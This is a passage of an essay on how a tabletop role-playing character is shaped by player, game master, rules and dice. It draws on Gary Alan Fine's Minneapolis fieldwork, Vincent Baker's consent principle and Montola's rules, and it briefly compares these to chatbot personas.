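# Who authors a tabletop role-playing character: player, game master, rules and dice

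## How a tabletop role-playing game works and what determines a character

People play a tabletop role-playing game mainly by talking, describing what characters do in an imagined world. The first commercial one, Dungeons & Dragons, came out in 1974 as three slim booklets in a box, and its publisher still labelled it a set of rules for wargames, as Zagal and Deterding recount in *Definitions of “Role-Playing Games”*. Its designers, Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson, kept the dice, numerical scores and referee of the miniature wargame, and gave each player one character to run. Other publishers soon followed with games about spacefarers, cowboys, spies and vampires.

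Four things shape a character in a tabletop role-playing game: the choices of the player who runs her, the narration of the game master, the written rules, and random rolls, usually of dice. They mix so closely in play that it can be hard to tell which of them determined a given trait or action. People now ask what determines chatbot personas, the characters that language models present in conversation. A company trains the model and writes standing instructions for it, a user steers the conversation, and software picks each next piece of text partly at random, so a persona also has several sources and no obvious single author.

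### Around the table

A typical group has one game master and three to six players, who meet in someone's home or on a video call for a session of a few hours. The game master describes the world and applies the rules. The role is called Dungeon Master in Dungeons & Dragons and referee in Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player runs a player character, a character whose decisions one player normally makes. The game master runs all the non-player characters, such as guards, shopkeepers and dragons. Each player also keeps a character sheet, the written record of a character's scores, skills, possessions and history.

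Play follows a three-step loop, according to D&D Beyond's *Playing the Game*, a chapter of the current official rules. The Dungeon Master describes a scene, the players describe what their characters do, and the Dungeon Master narrates the results, which usually leave the players with something new to decide. The pace is slower than a newcomer might expect. D&D Beyond's *The Basics* advises Dungeon Masters to count on at least three "things" an hour, such as exploring a cave, talking with a creature or getting past a deadly trap. Sessions make up adventures, and adventures make up campaigns, which can keep the same characters in play for as long as the players stay interested.

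Much of the talk at the table is not part of the story. Players check a rule, tease each other, look something up on a sheet and then speak a line in character, and the others follow these shifts without trouble. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine described this as moving between frames, or understandings of what is going on.

The shared imagined space is what the participants together accept as true in the fiction. Agreement matters because there is usually no board to look at. Monte Cook, a role-playing game designer, gives an example in *shared imaginary space* of three children playing, one of whom announces that he is digging for treasure on a beach while the other two still have the ship at sea. Cook doesn't mind this if the children are having fun, but he thinks a role-playing game needs a common picture. Montola (2008), in *The Invisible Rules of Role-Playing*, objects to the phrase itself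 because nothing imaginary can be truly shared. Each player hears the same words and fills in the rest privately, and some of what a player imagines about a character is never spoken aloud. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to define the space by what people accept rather than what they picture. One player may picture a brick wall and another a stone one, but the difference matters only when it affects play, such as when a character tries to wedge a knife into the mortar.

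Scholars have never settled on a definition of the role-playing game. Zagal and Deterding attribute this partly to the name covering several forms (tabletop, live-action, single-player computer, online multiplayer) and partly to designers, fans and academics defining it for different purposes. Some theorists of games in general treat it as a borderline case, either because nobody wins or because a human game master can always change the rules. But Zagal and Deterding mainly blame the search for an essence. They argue that role-playing games are social practices, and that what counts as one depends on how a particular group uses the word at a particular time. Definitions also imply value judgments, as when a writer who defines the game as shared storytelling implies that the good games are the ones with good stories.

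Their alternative is to list features that keep recurring, with no single feature required. The designer's essay in Yaruki Zero Games' *What is an RPG?* takes a similar approach, noting that most people asked to think of a bird will picture a sparrow or a hawk, but a penguin is also a bird. The group described above is the typical case, like the sparrow. Games with no game master or no dice are less typical, and they are useful here because one of the four usual sources is missing. Swan, whom Zagal and Deterding quote, wrote in 1990 that a role-playing game is an improvised novel with all the participants as its authors. That may be true, but it should not be settled by definition.

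### A thief at a wall

Suppose that Nadia plays a thief named Wren and Tom is the game master. Tom tells her that an old stone wall, twelve feet high and covered in wet ivy, surrounds the merchant's garden, and that a lamp burns beside its only gate. Nadia says that Wren doesn't trust the gate. "She takes her boots off and goes over the wall. She learned to climb barefoot, down at the harbour." Tom asks for a roll. Nadia rolls an 8 on a twenty-sided die, adds the 5 on her character sheet and says, "Thirteen." "That isn't enough," Tom says. "You get one hand over the top and then the ivy tears away. You're on your back in the street, and a dog has started barking." Nadia decides how Wren reacts and says, "She lies there and laughs."

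| Fact about Wren | What settled it |
|---|---|
| She is strong and has trained as a climber | Nadia, choosing among options in the rules when she made the character |
| Strength and training together add 5 to the roll | The written rules |
| She avoids the gate and tries the wall | Nadia |
| She learned to climb barefoot at the harbour | Nadia, and Tom let it stand |
| She fails to get over | The die, against a number that Tom had set |
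| The ivy tears and she lands on her back | Tom |
| She laughs about it | Nadia |

Several rows have two entries, and even the rows with one are incomplete. Nadia invented Wren's laugh, but Wren would have had nothing to laugh at without Tom's ivy. The die produced only a number. The rules turned that number into a failure, and Tom supplied everything that made the failure a particular event in Wren's life.

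In a similar moment from the sample session that Zagal and Deterding wrote for their chapter, a player attacks with a spear and rolls two ones. The referee tells him that his character slipped on a loose rock, missed and dropped the spear. The referee added the slip and the rock, which neither the player nor the dice had specified.

### The basic roll

Nadia rolled because Tom asked her to. In Dungeons & Dragons, a player rolls when the Dungeon Master judges that an attempt could either succeed or fail. If the wall had been low and dry, Tom could have simply told her that Wren made it over. So a person usually decides when chance enters a character's story.

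To make the roll, the player throws a twenty-sided die, or d20, adds any modifiers that apply, and compares the total with a target number. The roll succeeds if the total equals or exceeds the target. Wren's Strength score of 16 gives a +3 modifier, and training in the relevant skill adds another +2 at low levels, for a total of +5. The rules supply targets for certain tasks, and D&D Beyond offers a scale that runs from 5 for a very easy task through 15 for a medium one to 30 for something nearly impossible. Tom, as Dungeon Master, has the final say and picked 15.

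With 5 to add, Nadia needed at least a 10 on the die. Eleven of the twenty faces (10 to 20) would have done, so her chance was 11/20, or 55%. More generally, with a modifier *m* and a target *T*, the chance of success is

(21 + *m* − *T*) / 20

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. One point on either side of the comparison is worth five percentage points, whoever is responsible for it. If Nadia had not given Wren any training in climbing, the chance would have been 45%. If Tom had thought the wet ivy made the climb hard and set the target at 20, it would have been 30%. At a target of 10 it would have been 80%, and the thirteen that Nadia actually rolled would have carried Wren over the wall.

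Tom had another way to change the odds. The Dungeon Master can decide that circumstances put a character at a disadvantage, so the player rolls two dice and keeps the lower. Both dice must come up 10 or better, and the chance of success falls from 55% to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), roughly the same as if the target were raised by five. With advantage, the player keeps the higher die, and the chance rises to about 80%.

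The numbers also change as a character gains experience. By level 17 the bonus for training has grown from +2 to +6. If Wren's Strength has also reached 20, the usual maximum for a player character, she adds 11 to her roll and gets over the same wall 85% of the time. An experienced character's success therefore depends less on luck than a beginner's, at least on tasks suited to beginners.

Games use dice partly to stop players from narrating their own victories. *Tabletop Roleplaying Games as Procedural Content Generators* (Guzdial, Acharya and colleagues, 2020) points out that without some randomness a player could end every fight by announcing "I hit it and it dies". It also shows that the kind of dice matters. On a single twenty-sided die (d20), every face is equally likely. In games descended from *Apocalypse World*, players mostly roll two six-sided dice and add them: 6 or less is a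 failure, 7 to 9 is a partial success or a success at some cost, and 10 or more is a full success. Before any modifiers, 15 of the 36 combinations fail, 15 succeed in part and only 6 succeed outright. Characters in these games tend to succeed only partly or at some cost because a designer chose those dice and thresholds before any player created a character.

After the roll, the game master again describes what happens, but the player determines what her character thinks and how the character acts and talks. D&D Beyond explains the word "roleplaying" this way. Tom can say that Wren falls to the street, but if he had added that she burst into tears, many players in Nadia's place would have protested. A player can lose some of this control when a spell attacks her character's mind. The spell calls for a saving throw, a roll to resist a threat, and if the character fails it, the player may no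 longer decide what she thinks.

### Three questions in one

A sensible person could say that the die determined that Wren fell off the wall, or that Tom did, or that Nadia did by sending her up there. All three answers could be right, because "who determines the character?" combines three questions with different answers.

One is what made a difference, meaning anything without which, or with something else in its place, Wren would have turned out otherwise. The 8 on the die passes this test, and so do Tom's 15, the +5 and the decision to avoid the gate. Something can pass without having a mind. Guzdial and colleagues apply this view to the whole game by treating it as a generator, a system that takes in players and written mechanics, uses random values and produces stories. Players, rules, dice and everything the group has already established are all parts of this system, and each biases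 the stories it produces. This is a good way to study influence and even allows some of it to be measured. For example, moving the target from 15 to 20 lowers Wren's chance of success by 25 percentage points. But a part can have a great deal of influence without having any rights or duties.

Who had the right to decide is a question of narrative authority, the recognised right to say what is true about some part of the fiction. Montola treats the allocation of this authority among the participants as part of what role-playing is. He describes a very common split in which the player has the final say over the character's thoughts and feelings, controls the character's scores only as far as the rules permit, and has some freedom with minor physical details. Some groups would let Nadia invent a childhood at the harbour or a sister for Wren, while stricter ones would let her decide only what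 Wren consciously chooses to do. Any such arrangement depends on the group's consent. The designer Vincent Baker based his definition of "system" on that consent, and Black & Green Games reproduces the definition as the means, including printed rules, "by which the group agrees to imagined events during play."

Having the right to decide something about a character is often separate from influencing her. If another player had muttered "try the wall", the remark might have changed everything Wren did that night, but that player would still have had no right to move her. Tom may well have had the right to strike out the barefoot childhood, but he didn't use it. The die has no authority of its own, and its result binds Nadia because she and the others agreed beforehand to abide by it.

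That leaves the question of who authors the character and answers for her. A contributor is anyone or anything that makes a difference to the character. An author must also meet a further condition, such as intention, control or responsibility, but there is dispute about which one. Writers on role-playing tend to use the word more loosely. *Role-Play, Improvisation, and Emergent Authorship* (2016) applies "emergent authorship" to a bottom-up process that leads to co-created, unexpected outcomes, and Jones (2025), in *What will you do?*, writes of a "dialogic authorship" in which players and developers create the story together from moment to moment. Both phrases suit what happens at a table, but they describe how the fiction comes about and don't identify which of the people involved is an author in the stricter sense.

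Wren's fall shows why the condition matters, because nobody intended it. Nadia wanted her thief in the garden, and Tom had chosen a target number that made success slightly more likely than failure. If authorship requires intention, the fall may have no author, although the torn ivy does. Tom has a better claim to be the fall's author if control is enough, since he could have set a different target number or not asked for a roll.

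The question of who is responsible has a different answer again, and the habits of actual groups offer some guidance. Guzdial and colleagues observe that a player who harms the other players' characters can quickly ruin a game, and that game masters sometimes deal with such players harshly. The group blames the player, even though the harm took place in the fiction and probably involved dice. If Wren robs a sleeping companion, the others will complain to Nadia, and her good roll will not be much of an excuse.

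## Person, player and character: Gary Alan Fine's study of Minneapolis gamers

When the other players complain to Nadia about something her thief, Wren, did, they treat the two as separate but expect Nadia to answer for Wren. The American sociologist Gary Alan Fine, who spent much of the late 1970s among gamers in Minneapolis, described this arrangement in *Shared Fantasy* (1983) by dividing each participant into a person, a player and a character. Many later scholars have started from that division. Fine's theory is about what people mean and know during play, so it doesn't directly explain who authors a character, but it does show how often the reasons for a character's behaviour lie outside the fiction.

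### Friday nights at a police station

In *Legendary Creatures and Small Group Culture* (1982), an article from the same research, Fine describes playing with and observing several groups over eighteen months and interviewing about two dozen gamers at length. Most of the games took place on Friday evenings in the community room of a Minneapolis police station, which was central and free to use. People began arriving around seven. A few volunteered or were persuaded to referee, and four to twelve players joined each referee at a table. A game usually lasted four to eight hours. The players ranged from ten-year-olds to a few people in their forties, and fewer than one in ten was female. Dungeons & Dragons was the most popular game nationally, but these groups preferred Chivalry & Sorcery, a game of feudal warfare and magic with a 128-page rulebook.

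Cannibal Halfling Gaming's *Shared Fantasy Review* identifies the club as the Golden Brigade and dates the research to 1977–1979. Fine joined as an ordinary member. After a year, he had run sessions of Chivalry & Sorcery and been invited to the home campaign of M.A.R. Barker, the creator of Empire of the Petal Throne. Another review, *Recent Reads* (2006), puts the fieldwork at about two years, slightly more than the eighteen months given in Fine's article.

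Fine's portrait of these gamers may not fit other gamers of the period. He recorded players having their characters rape women in the fiction, but a commenter on the Cannibal Halfling review reported asking Lee Gold, of the fanzine *Alarums and Excursions*, who said this did not happen in her West Coast circle. Fine's division into person, player and character probably applies more widely than his portrait, because any tabletop group has people, a game and a fiction to keep apart.

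### One remark, three frames

Fine took the idea of a frame from Erving Goffman. In *Tiny Publics and Social Worlds*, Fine and Keller's 2021 interview, he recalls taking Goffman's seminar as an undergraduate while Goffman was writing *Frame Analysis*.

In *The Pretence Awareness Contexts and Oscillating Nature of Coaching Frames*, Harrop, Gibbs and Carter (2013) explain how Fine used Goffman's ideas about frames. For Goffman, a frame is a rough working agreement that people seldom state. People begin from a primary framework, their ordinary understanding of a situation, and can transform it in two ways. In a keying, everyone involved knows about the change, as when two friends play-fight. In a fabrication, some people mislead others about what is going on, as in a prank or a con.

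Fine thought games were ideal material for this kind of analysis, because players choose to become absorbed in another realm of experience. He concentrated on three levels. The first is the primary framework, which consists of people with jobs, friendships and schedules. The second is the game, which consists of players who follow the written rules and the group's unwritten ones. The third is the fiction, which consists of characters whom the players control and, in some sense, enact.

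Suppose that in a later session Wren is hiding in a cellar, badly hurt, and Nadia says, "I can't take much more of this." She could be speaking at any of the three levels, as a person, as a player or as the character.

| Who is speaking | What the remark means | What she knows | What she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the person | It is late and she has an early train | Her own life, the other people in the room, how a phone works | What it is like to live by stealing |
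| Nadia, the player | Wren has three hit points left, the score for how much injury she can survive | The rules, the scores and whatever anyone has said at the table | Whatever Tom has kept secret |
| Wren | She is bleeding and wants help | The harbour, the city's locks, the people who buy stolen goods | Dice, scores, trains and any conversation out of her hearing |

The other players have to decide what Nadia means before they can respond sensibly. One might offer to stop for the night, another might spend a healing spell, and a third might answer in character that the guards have nearly gone. Nadia may also mean all three things at once. If Wren then gives up and goes home, the real cause could be Nadia's train, but Wren needs a reason of her own, and anyone hearing the story later would think she left because of the wound.

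People also change frames in the middle of a sentence. In an example that Harrop and colleagues take from Fine, a player starts asking in mock-medieval English about an inn, breaks off to ask the others where they are, and then finishes the question in the same style.

### Pretending not to know

The person, player and character each have their own knowledge, and people keep these separate partly out of good manners. Fine described this with the term "awareness context", borrowed from the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who had used it to describe who knows whose identity in an encounter. A context is closed when someone lacks the knowledge. In a pretence context, people have the knowledge but act as though they don't, as when dinner guests all know that one of them works in a disreputable bank and avoid the subject.

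Glaser and Strauss were writing about what people know of each other. Harrop and colleagues explain that Fine extended the idea to the several selves of one participant. Wren's context should be closed with respect to Nadia, so Wren shouldn't know about Nadia or anything that only Nadia has heard. But this is always a pretence, because player, person and character "share a brain", in Fine's phrase. Participants sometimes ignore the separation.

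Players have to pretend that their characters don't know what the players have overheard, because so much of the game happens aloud in one room. Imagine that two other players have turned against Wren and ask Tom, in front of Nadia, how the rules handle poison. That evening their characters offer Wren some soup. If Wren refuses it because of what Nadia overheard, she is acting on something she could not have learned in the fiction, and nobody at the table can plot against anyone again. So Nadia should let her eat. But Wren is a suspicious thief who might have refused the soup anyway, and Nadia can no longer tell, even from her own instincts. She has to guess what she would have decided for Wren if she had known less, and some players would rather let the dice decide.

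Groups can avoid the problem of players knowing more than their characters by keeping the players ignorant too. In the games Fine observed, the referee rolled the dice himself when the players weren't supposed to know the result, and players passed him notes about things they wanted to do in secret.

A character can also know things the player doesn't, as when a wizard knows how to perform a ritual. A player can pretend to have forgotten something, but she can't act on knowledge she never had. Instead, the rules may reduce Wren's skill with locks to a bonus on a roll, Tom may tell Nadia what a burglar would notice about the window, or Nadia may make something up, as she did with the harbour. Much of what other people contribute to a player's character makes up for knowledge the player lacks.

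People also pretend ignorance outside fiction. Harrop and colleagues studied people coaching newcomers in multiplayer computer games. The coach often sees strategically important information while helping and then has to carry on as if he had not. In a role-playing game, by contrast, the player can attribute the ignorance to a character.

### Absorption that comes and goes

Fine called a player's absorption in a game "engrossment". In a passage quoted in a chapter-by-chapter discussion of his book, *Shared Fantasy* (2011), he describes it as a "flickering involvement" that depends on events in the game world. Players are engrossed when they face a monster, but once the encounter ends they may go back to politics, girlfriends or the latest science fiction novel while the game continues.

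Dice results also have to cross between frames. Fine compares a six in backgammon, which moves a piece six spaces along a board, with a six in a fantasy game, which might mean that a character has bashed an opponent. The opponent is hurt within the fiction even if nothing on the table moves.

A referee can use events in the fiction to bring distracted players back to it. Fine noticed that players grew restless and chatty during routine encounters, which the dice produced in large numbers, and that an impressive creature restored their attention. In one game a gorgon attacked the party, and the players had to work out how to avoid turning to stone. They watched its reflection in their shields and shot it with arrows.

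"Flickering" may overstate how completely one frame replaces another. *Framing Strategies in Role-Playing Games* (Jara, 2018) places role-play at the border between reality and fiction, where players are both immersed in the story and aware that it is a story. Fine's account of pretended ignorance seems to require both. A player can keep Wren from acting on something the player overheard only if she remembers, while speaking as Wren, that Wren didn't hear it.

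### Playing a role and playing oneself

Some players use the character mainly to act in the imagined world as themselves, while others try to do what the character would do. Fine called the chapter on this subject "Role-Playing and Self-Playing". One young gamer told him that living as "your same character", meaning his real self, would be less enjoyable, but many people played that way at least some of the time.

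It can be hard to tell whether a choice comes from the character's traits or the player's own judgment. Wren may have avoided the gate because thieves are cautious or because Nadia thought it was the best tactic, and either reason would have sent her to the wall. A trait that gets the character into trouble is a better test. According to *Recent Reads*, Fine found that older players were more willing to act out traits that harmed a character's prospects of "winning". Wren's laugh after her fall is a small example, since a player thinking only of success would have kept her quiet.

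Players who role-play do not always invent the role. Fine observed that the groups reduced legendary creatures to a few memorable traits, which reminded players how to play them. Hobbits were small, had furry feet and tended to steal. The rules also gave them exceptional resistance to disease, but players found this uninteresting and rarely mentioned it. Virtually every gamer had read *The Lord of the Rings*. A player whose hobbit stole a purse was therefore choosing to role-play, but the role was a caricature that the group had made out of Tolkien.

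In *I Am My Character* (2013), Heather Shay complicates the division between role and self. Shay, who had been playing for years, spent nineteen months as a participant-observer in a gaming group, interviewed twenty gamers at length, and studied email lists and websites. Her first character was a mad vampire who believed she was the queen of France, and Shay remembers the pleasure of pretending to be someone else while keeping the parts of herself she wanted. She found that the gamers tended to create slightly better versions of themselves, and she argues that they used these characters to try out other moralities and possible selves.

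A player's claim that "I am my character" is better understood as being about where the character came from and what she means to the player. In Fine's terms, the player seems to have merged two levels that should stay separate. But Shay also describes gamers testing the limits of what their characters could survive, which appealed to them because the character's life was at stake and their own was not. They could identify with a character and still rely on being separate from it. The claim would support calling the player an author, much as a novelist might say the same of a heroine, though it doesn't rule out help from others. Shay reports that gamers showed they were cooperative partly by helping one another create interesting characters.

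### Rolls that didn't count

Fine described dice as the means of determining actions in these games, but also reported that people set the results aside. One referee told him about rolling an encounter with brigands for three players. The referee was tired of brigands and fighting men, so he had the players meet a pool of water that was coming toward them instead. Other referees discarded a monster if it would inevitably kill the party, because they thought keeping the game going mattered more than following the dice.

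Suppose one result in six on an encounter table would kill the whole party. If the referee rerolls that result once and accepts the second roll, the risk of losing everyone falls from 1/6 to 1/36, or just under 3 per cent. If he keeps rerolling until he gets an encounter the party could survive, the risk falls to zero, and the dice determine only which of the monsters he allows will appear.

A referee also makes a choice when he lets a roll stand. A Dungeons & Dragons player complained to Fine about referees who spared the party one deadly creature and then, five minutes later, after someone had called them a name, allowed an equally hard one and cited the dice as the reason. By then the dice were an excuse, because a referee who has shown that he will overrule a fatal roll shares responsibility for the next one he allows.

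Players altered results too. Fogarty's review of the book, also titled *Shared Fantasy*, notes that Fine discusses participants' dice-rolling rituals and their attempts to manipulate the random elements of play. This manipulation would be cheating in a competitive game, but Cannibal Halfling Gaming highlights Fine's observation that cooperation makes it debatable, since a false hit against a dragon may help everyone at the table. Even so, the player then decides what happened instead of the dice. If Nadia had reported her 8 as a 12, Wren would have been in the garden because Nadia wanted her there, and the others would have thought it was luck.

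In Goffman's terms, a secretly altered roll looks like a fabrication, because it gives people a false belief about what is going on. But Goffman did not count bluffing in poker as fabrication, since everyone who plays has agreed to it. A referee's hidden reroll could count or not, depending on whether the group knows that its referee changes rolls. If the players know, they have agreed to let his judgement, as well as the dice, decide what happens.

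Whatever the referee does with the dice, his power is limited because players can leave. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2007), Fine says that players jokingly called the referee God, but that a god whose demands became too imperious might find himself without believers.

### Where an author would fit

Fine's three levels make slightly too few distinctions within the fiction. When Nadia said at the wall, "She takes her boots off and goes over the wall," she was telling a story, neither speaking as Wren nor discussing the rules. Daniel Mackay, who wrote about role-playing as a performing art in 2001, keeps the person and the player but divides the fictional level into a raconteur, an addresser and a character. This separates telling the story, as Nadia does, and stating what is so from acting as someone inside it. The blogger who discussed Fine's chapter on frames similarly suggests that some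 storytelling games have added a frame in which the player acts as an author.

The extra layers help because they show that Wren's childhood at the harbour came into being when Nadia spoke as a narrator, and that Wren couldn't have been its author, since she did not exist at the point where anyone was choosing. But Tom also narrates, and he tore the ivy from the wall. Knowing which layer someone is speaking in doesn't settle whether they had the right to say it. Montola approached that question by using Fine's frames to sort different kinds of rules.

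Players share the character level. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two imaginary players, Roberta and Callum, who each keep a rough psychological model of both characters in their game. Callum can surprise Roberta with what his bard does, within limits set by what they both already know about the bard, and then both revise their models. If this is right, the other players help keep a character consistent even when they say nothing, because the character's player knows what they will find believable.

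The people who write the rules are usually not at the table, and they don't appear in the frames. Fogarty objects that Fine pays too little attention to the written rules and the rewards they offer, which often give players their reason for doing something. Fine did discuss the commercial side in *Mobilizing Fun* (1989). Players changed the rules of Dungeons & Dragons and came to feel that the game was theirs, while its publisher, TSR, held the legal rights and could bring out new rulebooks. He argued that even a group that disregarded the official version had to take it into account. A designer can therefore change what Wren can do without occupying any of the three levels in Nadia's game.

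The model is most useful for tracing a character's act back to someone responsible for it. Fogarty points out that the rules gave players a reason to fight monsters but no comparable reason to commit sexual violence. When their characters did so, the players could not attribute it to the game's rewards, and Fine treated the content as evidence of how they thought about relations between men and women generally. The character committed the act only in the fiction, while the player chose it and the person held the attitude behind it.

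In a milder case from the 1982 article, one group had captured a pegasus and the players were arguing over who owned it. One player decided that his character, who was supposed to be devout, wouldn't tolerate the quarrel, and he passed the referee a note saying that he was cutting the animal's rope. The pegasus flew off, and some of the other players were angry. Fine took the episode to show that the group might punish an action against a companion's interests even if the character would have done it. Several weeks later, after the same player had missed a meeting, a fellow player told him, "You were eaten by a were-pegasus."

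## Who may say what is true: Vincent Baker's principle and games that divide authority differently

The designer Vincent Baker made up a case that role-players know as the smelly chamberlain. The players in a fantasy game secretly agree that a chamberlain smells bad, and whenever he comes into a room, their characters keep their distance and open the windows. The game master insists that he doesn't smell. People on the EN World forum have argued over the case in several threads. In one of them, *What does it mean to "Challenge the Character"?*, a poster asks whose view prevails. Does the man smell, are the characters hallucinating, or can the game master insist that they don't really think he smells?

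Everyone here has kept to the usual division of authority, in which players decide what their characters think and the game master decides what the world is like. But what a sane person thinks depends on what she perceives. pemerton, in *Monte Cook on what rules are for*, concludes that the game master's authority over the world always includes some authority over a character's mind. He gives a more ordinary example of a kind of dispute that he says can break up a game. A player says her character attacks a man for being evil, and the game master replies that the character's own spell has just found no evil in him.

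Other posters defended the division of authority by suggesting that the characters might be deluded or teasing the chamberlain, or that smelliness might be a matter of taste. If it is a matter of taste, the game master can describe a lady leaning in close to whisper to him and leave the players to wonder whether she is used to the smell. That works for mild disgust, but if the players insist that he smells like a skunk, somebody has to give way. A participant in another thread, *RPGing and imagination*, had never seen such a dispute that one sentence couldn't settle. He may be right that they are rare, but this one shows that everyone can stay within their recognised rights and still leave a fact about the fiction unsettled.

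### Agreement and the dice

Vincent Baker thinks that only agreement can settle what is true in the game. *Positioning* (2012) gives his principle in two versions. The first is his definition of "system" as whatever a group uses to agree on what happens. *More definitions* (D'Angelo, 2017) records that Ron Edwards, another designer, put it in a glossary as the "Lumpley Principle", after the name Baker uses online. This version is fairly modest, since a group that agrees to whatever the game master announces has a system, and so does a group that votes.

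In the second, older version, something that a person declares becomes true in the game when everyone assents, "and under no other conditions". Baker worked this out with the designer Emily Care Boss in the late 1990s. If Tom, Nadia and the others had all accepted that Wren got over the garden wall despite the 8 on the die, she would have been in the garden. Without their assent, the ivy would not have torn, whatever the die showed.

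Baker also drew the principle as a diagram. A cloud stands for the game world, and a die stands for the real things on the table, such as rulebooks and numbers on character sheets. Smiley faces between them stand for the players. Every arrow from the cloud to the die, or back, passes through a face. A commenter asked whether the faces were redundant, since the arrows could stand for what the players say and do. Another commenter, Kirk Mitchell, answered with the example of a character in a dungeon. The game may have no rule for being in a dungeon, but the player will only describe things that could happen in one, such as an escape attempt or a talk with another prisoner. The fiction limits what the player says without any dice, because the player remembers it and goes along with it.

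### Rules as the physics of the game world

The principle contradicted what Baker describes as the prevailing view of the time, that the rules are the physics of the game world. On that view, Wren's +5 measures how well she climbs, the target of 15 measures how hard the wall is to climb, and the roll determines what happens when she tries. The participants discover the result, much as they would discover whether a real ladder was long enough. Monte Cook came close to this view when he wrote in a column that the rules "form the basis of the shared reality". One attraction of the view is that it gives players something to discover. In the thread about Cook's column, a defender of puzzle games argued that players in such games are working out a hidden mechanism, and that "negotiation" describes this poorly.

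Dungeons & Dragons has contained both kinds of rule. In Gygax's first edition of Advanced Dungeons & Dragons, a fighter chained to a rock could make a saving throw against a dragon's breath. If the save succeeded, he escaped the worst of it, and the people at the table had to say how. Gygax suggested that the fighter had found a cleft in the rock, or that the chains had broken at the last moment. In the third edition, the same threat calls for a Reflex save, which depends on the character's Dexterity and represents a dodge. The rule now includes the explanation, which is sometimes awkward. A monk standing in a low room full of orcs can come through a fireball unharmed while the orcs burn, and players have argued online about how he dodged without moving.

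The choice between the two kinds of rule affects what sort of person the character is. If a 1 on a twenty-sided die represents a clumsy attack, even a great swordswoman attacks clumsily about once in every twenty swings. If the 1 means only that the attack got her no closer to winning, her player can describe a skillful attack that the opponent parried. The rules settle the outcome in both cases, but in the second a person decides whether she was clumsy. Tom made the same kind of decision when he blamed Wren's fall on the wet ivy rather than on her climbing.

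Cook's defenders see no real conflict with Baker. They argue that a group that agrees before play to use certain rules has done most of its negotiating in advance. A participant in *RPGing and imagination* argued more carefully that people can always withdraw their acceptance, but once they have made a strong enough agreement they know they won't, and a rule can then dictate what happens. Someone replied in the same thread that people still have to do the imagining at the time, just as even a solemn promise has to be carried out when it falls due.

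Both seem right, because they are about different things. Agreement at the moment of play puts a fact into the fiction, and the earlier promise explains why someone may owe that agreement. pemerton makes this second point about Baker's own view, arguing that when a participant does what the rules provide for, the others assent almost automatically, and anyone who refuses invites the rest to ask what they think they are doing. Wren's fall could not be true until Nadia accepted it, but she would have been wrong to refuse.

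### What counts as consent

Ben Lehman, who designed the game Polaris, argued in the comments under Baker's post that "mutual consent" can mean very little. In the simplest kind of game, the only rule is that the game master says what happens. A player who dislikes a ruling can't bargain over part of it, so she consents only by not leaving, and she may have to stay until the next bus anyway. At the other extreme, Lehman sometimes runs the planning of a new game so that any objection to an idea, however small, rules out the whole idea, which also leaves no room for bargaining. He thought the principle misled people into picturing every event as a bargain, and he mocked this with the example of a player who hears that a dragon has done 9 points of damage, offers to take 5, and settles on 6.

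He proposed three questions to ask of any group:

1. What do people consent to: the whole game, each event, or something in between?
2. Do they negotiate, or can they only say yes or no?
3. Does consent stand until someone withdraws it, or is it missing until someone gives it?

The third question matters a good deal in the chamberlain's case. Suppose the characters have been opening windows for an hour before the game master realizes why. If silence counts as consent, the chamberlain has arguably smelled for that hour, and a game master who objects is trying to change an established fact. But if each fact needs spoken agreement, he has never smelled. Baker's principle doesn't settle which rule applies, and a group may not know which one it follows until its members disagree about a case like this.

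Baker replied that he agreed in full, and added that play often goes ahead without full informed consent. He compared it to Texas Hold 'Em, in which players commit before they know what cards are out. The comparison helps with secrets, which are otherwise hard to fit into the principle. In an example from *What does it mean to "Challenge the Character"?*, a player has his character reach for the rope in his backpack, and the game master tells him it is gone. Another player had passed the game master a note saying that her character stole it during the night. The rope's owner had at most agreed beforehand to a kind of game in which such things can happen without his knowledge, and most groups would hold him to that. Lehman's own game Bliss Stage requires more disclosure, since players must usually be told that a mission has secret goals or consequences, though not what they are.

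Lehman's questions make the second version of the principle look less like a description of harmony. It can describe both a table where everyone talks everything through and one where a single person decides and the rest put up with it. But under the principle, nothing becomes a fact in the game if no one accepts it, however clear the rulebook is. To find out who shaped a character, one also has to know who could propose facts about her and who could reject them.

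### Who holds which power

Montola's *The Invisible Rules of Role-Playing* makes the division of authority part of the definition of role-playing, which consists of three rules that he thinks every role-playing game follows. The world rule is that role-playing is an interactive process of defining and redefining an imaginary world. The power rule is that the participants divide the power to define that world among themselves and recognise the division. The character rule is that players define the world through characters, within the limits of what is already true in it. He thinks that without the last two rules, the activity would be free make-believe or collaborative storytelling.

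Montola's power rule requires less than Baker's principle. Participants must recognise who holds which power, but the rule does not say they must assent to each event. In Lehman's terms, the unit of consent is the arrangement for Montola and the single fact for Baker. Montola's rule therefore fits the stolen rope better, while Baker's fits the chamberlain better, because there both sides recognise the arrangement but it does not settle the question.

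Montola adds four optional rules that many groups follow. One gives a player decisive power over the decisions of "a free-willed character", and another gives the game master power over most of what lies outside the characters. The other two are that numerical rules often govern the process, and that participants with more power usually have more information, so the game master knows the most. The word "free-willed" allows for spells that take control of a character, but it doesn't settle who decides that a character is no longer free.

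Baker's faces and Montola's participants include the people who wrote the game only if they are also playing. Jessica Hammer, a games researcher, included them in a 2007 essay that distinguished three kinds of authorship. Primary authors create a world and a set of rules. Secondary authors use that material to prepare a particular situation, which is usually the game master's work. Tertiary authors produce the events in play. In Wren's evening, the designers who made climbing a skill were primary authors, Tom was a secondary author when he put a wall around the merchant's garden, and Nadia and Tom were both tertiary authors once Wren took her boots off. The labels describe the order in which the work happens, not its importance.

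A random event from the fantasy game Torchbearer, discussed in the thread *RPGing and imagination*, shows how one kind of authorship builds on another. If the game master rolls a 13 on the table for a remote village, a tinker's cart is stuck in the mud. The designers wrote the tinker, his cart and the reward he offers for help. The game master has to name him and decide whether he waits by the road or comes stumbling through the rain toward the characters. The players can help him or leave him there. Some people in the thread said that the system contributed to the result, while others insisted that only the game master had said anything. On Hammer's account, the system's contribution came from the designers, who had made it some years earlier.

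### Three ways to divide one character

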